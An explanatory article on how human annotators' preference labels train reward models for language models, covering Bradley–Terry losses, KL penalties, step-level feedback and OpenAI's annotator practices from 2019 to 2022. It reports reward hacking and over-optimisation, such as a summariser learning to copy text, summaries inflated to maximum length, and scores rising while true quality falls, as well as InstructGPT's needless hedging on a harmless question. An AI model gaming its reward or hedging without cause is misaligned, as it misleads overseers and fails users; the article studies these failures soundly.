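# Human annotators in the post-training of language models: preference labels, reward models and feedback on reasoning steps

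## How human judgements become a training signal

A large language model gains most of its abilities in pretraining, a first phase in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both patterns occur in its training text. Developers change this behaviour in a second phase, post-training, much of which relies on people who write, compare and grade outputs. The general term for these people is annotators, though research papers also call them labellers, raters, evaluators or AI trainers.

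*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how annotators helped train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 made to follow instructions. Annotators first wrote good answers to prompts, called demonstrations, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset covered about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, annotators then ranked several of the model's responses from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. In the last step, which involved no annotators, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

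Annotators at OpenAI also gave each response an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. OpenAI used these grades to evaluate its models. In other projects, a language model grades responses against written criteria, known as a rubric, and the grades serve as a reward for training. In mathematics, annotators also mark each step of a written solution as right or wrong.

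### Why annotators compare

A program can grade some tasks without human judgement, by matching a numerical answer against the known one or running code against its tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) names creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent interactions as work where several outcomes may be valid and no exact check exists. Lambert gives an example of such work in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, where the audience had to choose the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different commercial model.

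A developer can ask annotators to choose the better of two poems rather than write one, because people can often recognise good work that they could not produce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) started from this observation and applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Few people could steer a simulated body with many joints through a backflip, but most can see which of two attempts looks more like one. The annotators watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to choose. The researchers asked for choices instead of absolute scores because people found comparing easier, at least in some domains.

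Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a reward, can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to judge in full. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict the annotators' choices, and used that model to supply the reward. People gave feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

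### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer outputs a single number, the reward r, for a prompt and response together, instead of a probability for every possible next token. Annotators choose between responses rather than assigning values of r, so the developer needs a rule that links choices to rewards.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published such a rule in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that a judge picks A over B at A's share of the two strengths combined. With strengths of 3 and 1, a judge picks A three times in four. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook behind the course, derives the form that developers use. Write each strength as exp(r), so that r can be any number, positive or negative, and divide the top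 and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The last symbol, σ, is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming one half. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to convert the gap between two players' ratings into the chance of a win.

Training then looks for the reward model under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The probability of many independent choices is a product, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With a minus sign in front, the thing to maximise becomes a loss to minimise, and each choice contributes

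loss = −log P(the response that the annotator chose)

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability 0.73. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The training update widens the gap in the first case and narrows it in the second. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the rejected response, which is 0.27 if the annotator chose A and 0.73 if the annotator chose B.

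Each choice of A widens the gap between the two responses' scores, and each choice of B narrows it. If 73 annotators in 100 choose A, these effects balance at a gap of about 1.0. The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose A, not how much better A is. A slight improvement that every annotator notices produces a wider gap than a large one that no annotator can see.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same predicted probability of 0.73, and the same losses, as 1.2 and 0.2, so no number of preference labels can distinguish reward models whose scores differ only by a constant. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted all scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged 0. The constant can also differ between prompts. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt,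 adding 5 to every score for poems and nothing to scores for tax answers would not change any prediction. The labels therefore give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a tax answer's. Rescaling the scores does change the predictions. Doubling 1.2 and 0.2 to 2.4 and 0.4, for example, raises the predicted probability to 0.88. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should test a reward model on comparisons it has not seen and on downstream behaviour, and should not treat its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

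The Bradley–Terry model also makes assumptions about people that are sometimes false. If A scores 1.0 above B and B scores 1.0 above C, A must score 2.0 above C, which means annotators should prefer A to C 88 times in 100. But real annotators can prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone and C to A for its brevity, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Lambert's lecture adds that preferences shift with framing and over time, and that a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste. People defend the model mostly because it works well enough and keeps the calculations tractable.

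The formula that converts reward differences into choice probabilities allows for disagreement, which is common. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators who understood the task alike and tried to be consistent still differed a good deal, especially on pairs of similar outputs, because the questions had no unambiguous right answer. The formula handles accidental errors less well. If the reward model scores two outputs 10 points apart and an annotator clicks the lower-scored one by mistake, the loss is about 10, and the mistake affects training as much as a correct label that exposed a real error in the model. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that an annotator answers at random 10 per cent of the time. This keeps the probability of any choice from falling below 0.05, which limits the loss from a mistake to about 3.

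### What each format of label records

The loss needs only to know which of two responses won. Annotators often record more than that, or something else.

| Format | What the annotator enters | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | A or B | Which response is better, with no indication of how much |
| Graded preference | A point on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better" | Direction and strength; a tie, if the scale has a middle point |
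| Ranking | An order for several responses to one prompt | The direction of every pair in the list, with no distances |
| Rating | A score for one response taken alone, such as 1 to 5 | A level, which is comparable between prompts only if annotators use the scale alike |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval of one response | One bit, with no alternative in view |

Projects have collected human judgements in different forms. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of the field, lists early summarisation work that asked for the better of two summaries, InstructGPT's use of rankings, and the OpenAssistant dataset, for which crowdworkers rated the quality of each response.

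According to Lambert, developers commonly reduce a graded preference to a chosen and a rejected response before training and discard its strength. Meta tried to preserve the strength for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the reward gap inside the loss function's sigmoid. In Lambert's illustration, the chosen response has a rating of 5 and the rejected one a rating of 2, so the margin is 3. This raises the loss for a reward gap of 1.0 from 0.31 to 2.13, so training pushes the scores much further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

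Ties can go into the same loss. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a preference for each option, which pulls the two scores closer together. They discarded pairs that an annotator called incomparable.

Ranking lets an annotator compare many pairs while reading few responses. Ordering four responses gives six pairs, and ordering nine gives 36. These pairs are not independent, because each response appears in several of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern) in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all pairs from one prompt together. Ratings must be converted into pairs before the Bradley–Terry loss can use them, and one method pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one.

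Whatever the format, the winner of a pair is only the better of what the annotator saw. Both responses may be wrong.

### From score to behaviour

Once the reward model exists, the language model, called the policy, can be trained without annotators. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the algorithm makes the response more probable if it scored above a baseline and less probable if it scored below. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, commonly takes its baseline from another learned model that predicts the score. Group relative policy optimisation, a newer method that Yang and colleagues describe, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average score as the baseline, so any constant the reward model adds to every score for that prompt cancels out.

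A policy that pursues the score alone will leave the region where the score means anything. The reward model learned from responses much like those of the starting model, and on text of a very different kind its numbers are guesses, some of them far too high. Training finds those, and the result is over-optimisation, in which the score rises while real quality falls. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drift:

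adjusted reward = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the probability that the policy gives the response, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.23 for a response that is ten times more probable under the policy than under the starting model. The logarithm's average over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the term is usually called the "KL penalty".

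The value of β strongly affects how closely this keeps the policy to its starting point. At the exact optimum of the adjusted reward, the odds of A against B equal the starting odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). For the gap of 1.0 in the worked example, the odds are multiplied by about 7 when β is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The policy can therefore come to choose A over B almost every time, even though 27 in 100 annotators did not prefer A. Direct preference optimisation uses the same relation in reverse to fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Where a program can check the result, verifiable rewards need neither a reward model nor annotators' judgements, although people may still have written the problems and the reference answers.

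A developer can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, the language model writes N responses to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30 per cent of independent attempts. With ten attempts, a perfect reward model would raise the success rate to 97 per cent, the chance that at least one attempt is right, while a reward model that scored at random would leave it at 30. This makes best-of-N a convenient test of reward models as well as a way to get better answers. The method does not change the language model, and each answer takes N times as much computation to produce. If the developer then trains the language model on the highest-scoring responses, the method becomes rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in this kind of training.

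### Judging the result or the steps

The methods described so far attach one judgement to a whole response, which can miss faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a DeepMind language model. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly worked out that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote, nonsensically, that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and gave the correct answer, 12. The researchers deliberately chose an unusually bad example.

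Outcome feedback is a judgement on the final answer or on the response as a whole. Here it is favourable because 12 matches the answer key. Process feedback is a judgement on the steps, so the annotator accepts the first step and rejects the second. A preference label on a whole response is also outcome feedback, because it does not show which sentence decided the comparison.

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole solution is right, and its training labels usually come from an automatic check of the final answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns from feedback on individual steps and scores each one. Neither needs pairs of responses to compare. Each outputs a probability p of being correct, and the loss is −log p if the label is "correct" and −log(1 − p) if it is "incorrect". An output of 0.9 therefore means that about 90% of such solutions or steps are expected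 to be right, while a Bradley–Terry score has no such fixed meaning.

The face-mask solution is labelled correct in an ORM's training data, even though it contains a bad step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues acknowledge in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that their own ORM has this weakness, because their automatic grading accepted solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Their PRM scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If it gave the first face-mask step 0.95 and the second 0.10, the whole solution would score about 0.10, and best-of-N would choose almost any sound alternative instead.

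Annotators can label reasoning steps in more than one way. Annotators for Uesato and colleagues marked the first step with a major mistake, and the researchers then labelled all earlier steps correct and that step and all later ones incorrect. Lightman and colleagues asked annotators to mark each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. The neutral mark exists because a step in the middle of a solution can be correct without being useful. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists the difficulty of judging both correctness and usefulness as a drawback of process rewards.

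Process feedback is also more expensive than outcome feedback. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem at almost no cost, but a person has to read and understand the steps. Developers can avoid this human work by settling for rollout labels, which a model computes by finishing the solution many times from each step. Uesato and colleagues would use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete check of the result exists, and process feedback elsewhere. In a classroom, for instance, a program can easily filter out solutions with wrong answers before a pupil sees them, but it would let the face-mask solution through.

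## InstructGPT and its forerunners: how OpenAI selected and checked its annotators

A reward model learns the judgements of particular people, and the developer has to find those people, tell them what to look for and check their work. In 2019, 2020 and 2022, OpenAI published accounts of how it did this. In 2019 its researchers sent items to an outside company, which managed the annotators. By 2022 they were testing applicants themselves and answering annotators' questions in a chat room. OpenAI made most of these changes because a summariser had learned the wrong behaviour.

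### 2019: fast labels and a summariser that copied

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI trained GPT-2, one of its early language models, to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. OpenAI bought the labels from Scale AI, an annotation company. Each request contained one prompt and four outputs, and the annotator picked the best output. Offering four outputs instead of two collected more information each time an annotator read a prompt.

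The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10. Two good annotators often used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model's outputs changed. When most scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless annotator could also pass the quality filter with a simple strategy.

Scale ran the quality control. The researchers sent it written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had labelled themselves. A few trusted annotators learned the task from this material and labelled a large number of items. Scale built a benchmark from the items on which several of them agreed, so the benchmark tested people on the clear cases. Scale mixed these items into the work of its freelance annotators and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

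Five different annotators answered 5 per cent of all items, and two researchers later labelled a sample of 100 of these. Random choice among four options would give 25 per cent agreement. According to the paper's main text, the researchers agreed with Scale's annotators on 38 per cent of the sentiment items and 46 per cent of the Reddit summaries. The appendix gives those same two figures for agreement between pairs of annotators, and puts agreement between a researcher and an annotator at 44 per cent for sentiment and 38 per cent for summaries. The researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, well above the figures in either version. If the appendix is right, annotators judging summaries agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a standard different from the researchers'. The margins of error are wide enough for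 that gap to be chance, but the summariser's behaviour also suggests that the standards differed.

After training on 60,000 labels, the summariser copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news articles, although it had no built-in copying mechanism. It copied selectively. Across all Reddit posts, 28 per cent of its summaries began with the post's first three words, but the share was 0.2 per cent for posts that opened with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "okay".

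The researchers attributed the copying partly to their instructions, which told annotators to penalise statements that did not appear in the source but did not mention copying. They thought annotators following these instructions tended to choose copied sentences because these were usually true to the source. The reward model therefore learned to score copied text highly, and reinforcement learning made copying more common. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, the untrained model was accurate in only 6 of each 30, while the trained model was accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries.

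Accuracy alone did not seem to explain how strongly annotators liked copied text. They preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones on 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. They also preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences, which beat even the trained model on 55 per cent of posts and 60 per cent of articles. The researchers suspected that some annotators were checking mainly for copying, which takes much less time than deciding whether a paraphrase is faithful to the source. All of these preferences came from Scale's annotators, the same source as the training labels. The paper calls this kind of evaluation "perilous", because a model can score well by exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

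The researchers thought they had missed the problem partly because they collected labels online, with annotators judging the model's newest outputs while training continued. They retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, and Scale had to return labels quickly enough to keep up. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, that person's labels might already have affected the reward model. Online collection did help with summaries, where annotators preferred the resulting model in roughly two out of three comparisons with a model trained only on labels for the starting model's outputs. It made no difference for the style tasks, for which 5,000 labels were enough.

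In another incident, annotators had little control over a training run that went wrong. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce the text annotators liked least. The error also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model, which kept the text fluent. Because the instructions told annotators to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested giving annotators a way to stop training, like the cord that lets any worker in Toyota's factories stop the production line.

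### 2020: batches, training and regular feedback

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summarizing Reddit posts, this time with larger models, and replaced online label collection with batches. Annotators labelled a large set of comparisons, the researchers retrained the models on everything collected so far, and the next batch included summaries from the newer models. Because training runs did not have to wait for labels, the researchers had time to check the labels before using them.

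OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* puts the number of contractors on the project at about 80. OpenAI found them through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour rather than per summary, which removed one reason to hurry.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few annotators, then wrote instructions for the larger group. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. The researchers also wrote that no fixed rule could settle conflicts between these qualities, and that annotators would learn the trade-offs from practice and feedback.

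New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, the website immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept annotators who met minimum levels of speed and agreement with the researchers. In the main task, annotators read each summary before they saw the post and wrote down what they thought the summary meant. This brought out ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post would not notice. The annotators then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.

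The researchers checked the annotators' work throughout the project. Between 10 and 20 per cent of each annotator's items came from a common pool, so the researchers could compare annotators and show them where they differed. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, sometimes made video calls to individual annotators, and dismissed the weakest performers. To detect gradual changes in the annotators' standards, they tracked how often summaries from one fixed model beat summaries written by people, a comparison they included in most batches. The rate stayed roughly constant.

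On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues limited this set to pairs of summaries from a single model because they had labelled more of those than of any other kind. For the labels that trained the reward model, they put agreement at 73 per cent between annotators and researchers and 72 per cent among annotators. Each item offered two choices, so random answers would agree half the time, and these figures cannot be compared with those of 2019 without correcting for chance. It is more informative to compare annotators' agreement with researchers to the researchers' agreement among themselves, which annotators fell far short of in 2019 but matched in 2020.

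Much of the remaining disagreement came from the difficulty of the task. For example, one Reddit user was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and worried about crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not expressed, and about her bridal party. The other accurately reported her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law, but left out most of the post. Four annotators chose the first summary and three chose the second. On the hardest comparisons, researchers agreed only about 65 per cent of the time, but about 95 per cent when they had discussed them. That rise suggests that people often overlooked something or weighed it differently, and could be persuaded to change their minds.

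Taking the most common answer from three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. The project still usually collected one label per comparison so that it could afford to label more comparisons. Leaving out annotators with poor agreement did not improve the reward model. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than the others, but still better than none.

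The final dataset contained about 65,000 comparisons. When annotators compared models' summaries with those Reddit users had written, they preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, 43 per cent of the time. The project had changed the models, the timing of collection and the management of annotators together, so these results cannot show how much the better labelling contributed. The researchers also could not afford to test what would have happened if annotators had spent the same thousands of hours writing good summaries for a model to imitate.

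Annotators' habits still affected the model. They tended to prefer longer summaries, and according to OpenAI the models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed. Adjusting for length lowered the rate at which annotators preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones from 70 to 65 per cent. The reward model had a stronger bias towards length than people did. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76 per cent of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 63 per cent of the time. Optimising the policy further against the reward model eventually produced summaries that annotators judged to be worse.

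The 2020 project also cast some doubt on the harsher reading of the 2019 results. Annotators again preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary. This time the researchers examined 143 of the judgements, looked closely at the 20 in which the copied sentences had won by a wide margin, and found that the annotators' explanations made sense. Thirteen of the 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, often because their writers had assumed that readers had seen the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article. The 2019 annotators may have used a shortcut, but at least for news, some of their preference for copied text probably reflected a sound judgement that the reference summaries were poor.

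### 2022: a screening test and written instructions

InstructGPT had to handle many tasks besides summarisation. Most of its prompts came from customers trying out an earlier version on OpenAI's website, who asked for stories, advertisements, lists of ideas, answers and rewritten text. Some prompts touched on violence, sex or politics. Ouyang and colleagues therefore looked for annotators who could recognise harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. They hired about 40 through Upwork and Scale AI.

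OpenAI chose its annotators with a screening test of three tasks, two of which selected for agreement with its researchers. Applicants flagged prompts and responses that could arouse strong negative feelings, and ranked several responses to a customer's prompt by overall quality. The researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. Applicants also wrote responses to a small set of sensitive prompts.

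Successful applicants received an introduction to the project and detailed instructions for each task. As in 2020, they could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They could not ask customers what their prompts meant, so they were instructed to infer the intention as well as they could and to skip prompts that were too unclear. They also had to consider requirements that a user might leave unstated, such as that the answer should be true.

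InstructGPT could hedge too much. When asked what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and weight. The researchers had told annotators to reward responses that admitted uncertainty. They suspected that annotators had therefore favoured cautious answers in general, and that the reward model had learned this preference. The 2019 summariser had learned to copy in much the same way.

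Annotators also wrote the prompts needed to start the project, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, which did not follow them well. Some of these prompts were tasks the annotators made up, some included worked examples, and some were based on uses that people had described when applying for access. Annotators wrote about 11,300 of the 12,700 prompts in the demonstration data. Most prompts in the ranking data came from customers, with about 26,600 from them and 6,600 from annotators.

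### From rankings to a reward model

For each prompt in the ranking data, an annotator put between four and nine responses in order. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and Ouyang and colleagues averaged the Bradley–Terry loss over all of them:

loss for one prompt = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum over all pairs of log σ(r(better response) − r(worse response))

Suppose an annotator ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the reward model gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Of the six pairs, three have a gap of 1 and a loss of 0.31 each, two have a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.13 each, and one has a gap of 3 and a loss of 0.05. The average loss is 0.21. If the reward model swapped the scores of B and C, the average would rise to 0.37, because the loss for that pair would go from 0.31 to 1.31. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine responses,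 which form 36 pairs, from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

The reward model overfit because pairs from the same prompt share responses, so the researchers kept each prompt's pairs together. In a ranking of nine, every response belongs to eight pairs, so a shuffled dataset gives the reward model eight separate updates involving the same response in a single pass. When the pairs stay together, all 36 comparisons contribute to one update. This also saves computation, since the reward model scores each of the nine responses once and reuses the scores in every pair. Keeping the pairs together considerably improved accuracy on new comparisons.

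The ranking data's prompts, about 33,000 in all, yielded roughly ten times as many pairs of responses. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the researchers used it to train a language model with 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model took more computing power to run, and its training could be unstable. The instability was a particular drawback because the researchers also used the reward model as the starting point for the network that predicts scores during reinforcement learning.

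### Annotators who supplied no training data

A reward model trained on the judgements of 40 people might have learned only what those 40 liked. To find out, the researchers hired another group through the same companies. These held-out annotators supplied no training data and took no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training annotators did.

The held-out annotators agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, against 72.6 per cent for the training annotators. The training annotators had been screened for agreement with the researchers and skill with sensitive material, but not for agreement with each other. A higher agreement rate alone therefore does not show that a team was chosen more carefully.

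In another experiment, the researchers divided the training annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels of four, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been the test group. The reward models predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices of annotators whose labels they were trained on and 69.6 per cent of the choices of annotators in the test group, so most of what the models learned carried over to new annotators.

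No reward model could have reached 100 per cent, because the annotators disagreed with one another. If two annotators agree 72.6 per cent of the time, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right between 73 and 84 per cent of the time. The lower figure applies if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the higher one if every pair divides them in the same proportion. A result of 69.6 per cent could therefore be close to the limit or well below it. All five groups had passed the same test and worked from the same instructions, so the experiment shows that the reward model could predict the preferences of similar people. The researchers said that broader groups of users still needed study.

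In the best-known result, annotators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's responses 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 received a carefully chosen prompt with examples of the desired behaviour. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts had not appeared in training. These customers had written them for an instruction-following model, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results changed little when the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

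The models that annotators preferred were not always more truthful, however. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, most InstructGPT models gave more truthful and informative answers than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

### Helpful in training, truthful and harmless in evaluation

Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers described the latter two as what they really cared about. The two standards agree on most prompts but conflict when a user asks for something harmful. If a user requested abusive text, an annotator would tend to favour a response that supplied it when labelling training data, but a refusal in the final evaluation.

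The researchers explained that training a model to refuse would have required difficult decisions, which they left for later work. Whether a text is harmful depends on its use. Abusive sentences, for example, can help someone build a filter for abuse. The researchers had earlier asked annotators whether each response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because annotators had to guess too much about how the text would be used. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

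The finished model reflected the training priority. InstructGPT followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm, and when the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. This is consistent with its high preference scores because annotators marked only about 7 per cent of the prompts in the ranking data as sensitive, and an average over ordinary requests reveals little about cases where the two standards conflict.

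### Whose preferences the model learned

The InstructGPT paper states that its method fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, not to human values in general. The annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they were paid to follow instructions. OpenAI's researchers wrote those instructions and settled doubtful cases in the chat room, so their preferences also influenced the labels. Customers decided which tasks the model practised, and their interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. The customers were not representative of the public either, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's own networks.

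The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. Two years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had warned that researchers' own labels would probably be the wrong standard for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, and had recommended hiring annotators from the groups the technology affects. InstructGPT was much closer to such a task than summarising Reddit posts, but its screening test still compared applicants' answers with the researchers' own. A team of 40 people working full time could stay in close contact with the researchers, but it could not represent everyone who would use the model.

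To limit costs, OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons, so the data usually did not show whether a second annotator would have chosen differently. The researchers noted that when a text concerns a minority group, the preferences of annotators from that group might deserve more weight than the average. Such weighting requires knowing who disagreed and on which items, which a single label per comparison does not record.

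## Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2: collecting fresh preferences in weekly rounds

A preference label compares two responses from a model at one point in its training. Further training changes the model's responses, so the old labels become a poorer guide to which ones people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the longer answer was better in every pair that annotators saw, the reward model learns that longer is always better. The policy then learns to write ever longer answers, and the score keeps rising after the extra length has stopped being helpful.

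New labels on those longer answers would correct the reward model. Anthropic and Meta therefore collected preferences in roughly weekly rounds, using responses from their newest models each time.

### How true quality rises and then falls

The 2020 summarisation project showed how continued training against a fixed reward model leads to over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies stayed near the starting model and others moved far away. Annotators compared each policy's summaries with those written by Reddit users. With light optimisation, annotators liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, their approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with their choices, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse.

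An automatic measure can also fail as models change. ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, agreed with annotators about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate people. It agreed about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained with feedback.

Human labels cost too much for anyone to map the curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a model. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard, called the "gold" model, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score. Two formulas fitted the results:

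best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in true reward, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. The researchers estimated α and β from the data, separately for each method. A higher α makes the gain rise faster at first, and a higher β makes it start to fall at a smaller d.

For reinforcement learning with invented values of 1 for α and 0.3 for β, the true reward is 2.6 at a distance of 5, peaks at 3.1 near 10, drops to 2.0 at 20 and returns to its starting level at 28. A developer who sees only the reward model's score can't tell when the true reward has peaked.

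The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted those up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation did less damage. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size. Training on the same labels four times did not improve the gold score, while using four times as many labels improved it substantially. A larger policy gained less because it started higher, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

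The KL penalty did not improve the true reward at any given distance. It only made the policy stop sooner, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Over-optimisation also occurs when developers train without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of true reward.

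The gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as better. Real annotators make mistakes, and their choices can also differ from what the developer wants. Gao and colleagues named the second problem as the main thing their experiment left out.

### More labels or fresher labels

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a bell curve. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and reveals nothing about any others, so no policy can expect to do better than the best of 2M draws. The best of n draws improves only with the square root of log n. A limit of K on the policy's KL divergence imposes a similar ceiling, which grows with the square root of K. The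 achievable gain is therefore roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Increasing the number of labels a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, raises √(log M) by less than a quarter, from 3.0 to 3.7. The formula also implies that a developer should let K grow with log M, because a tighter limit wastes labels and a looser one risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used no human labels, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. The formula fitted closely, but for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root.

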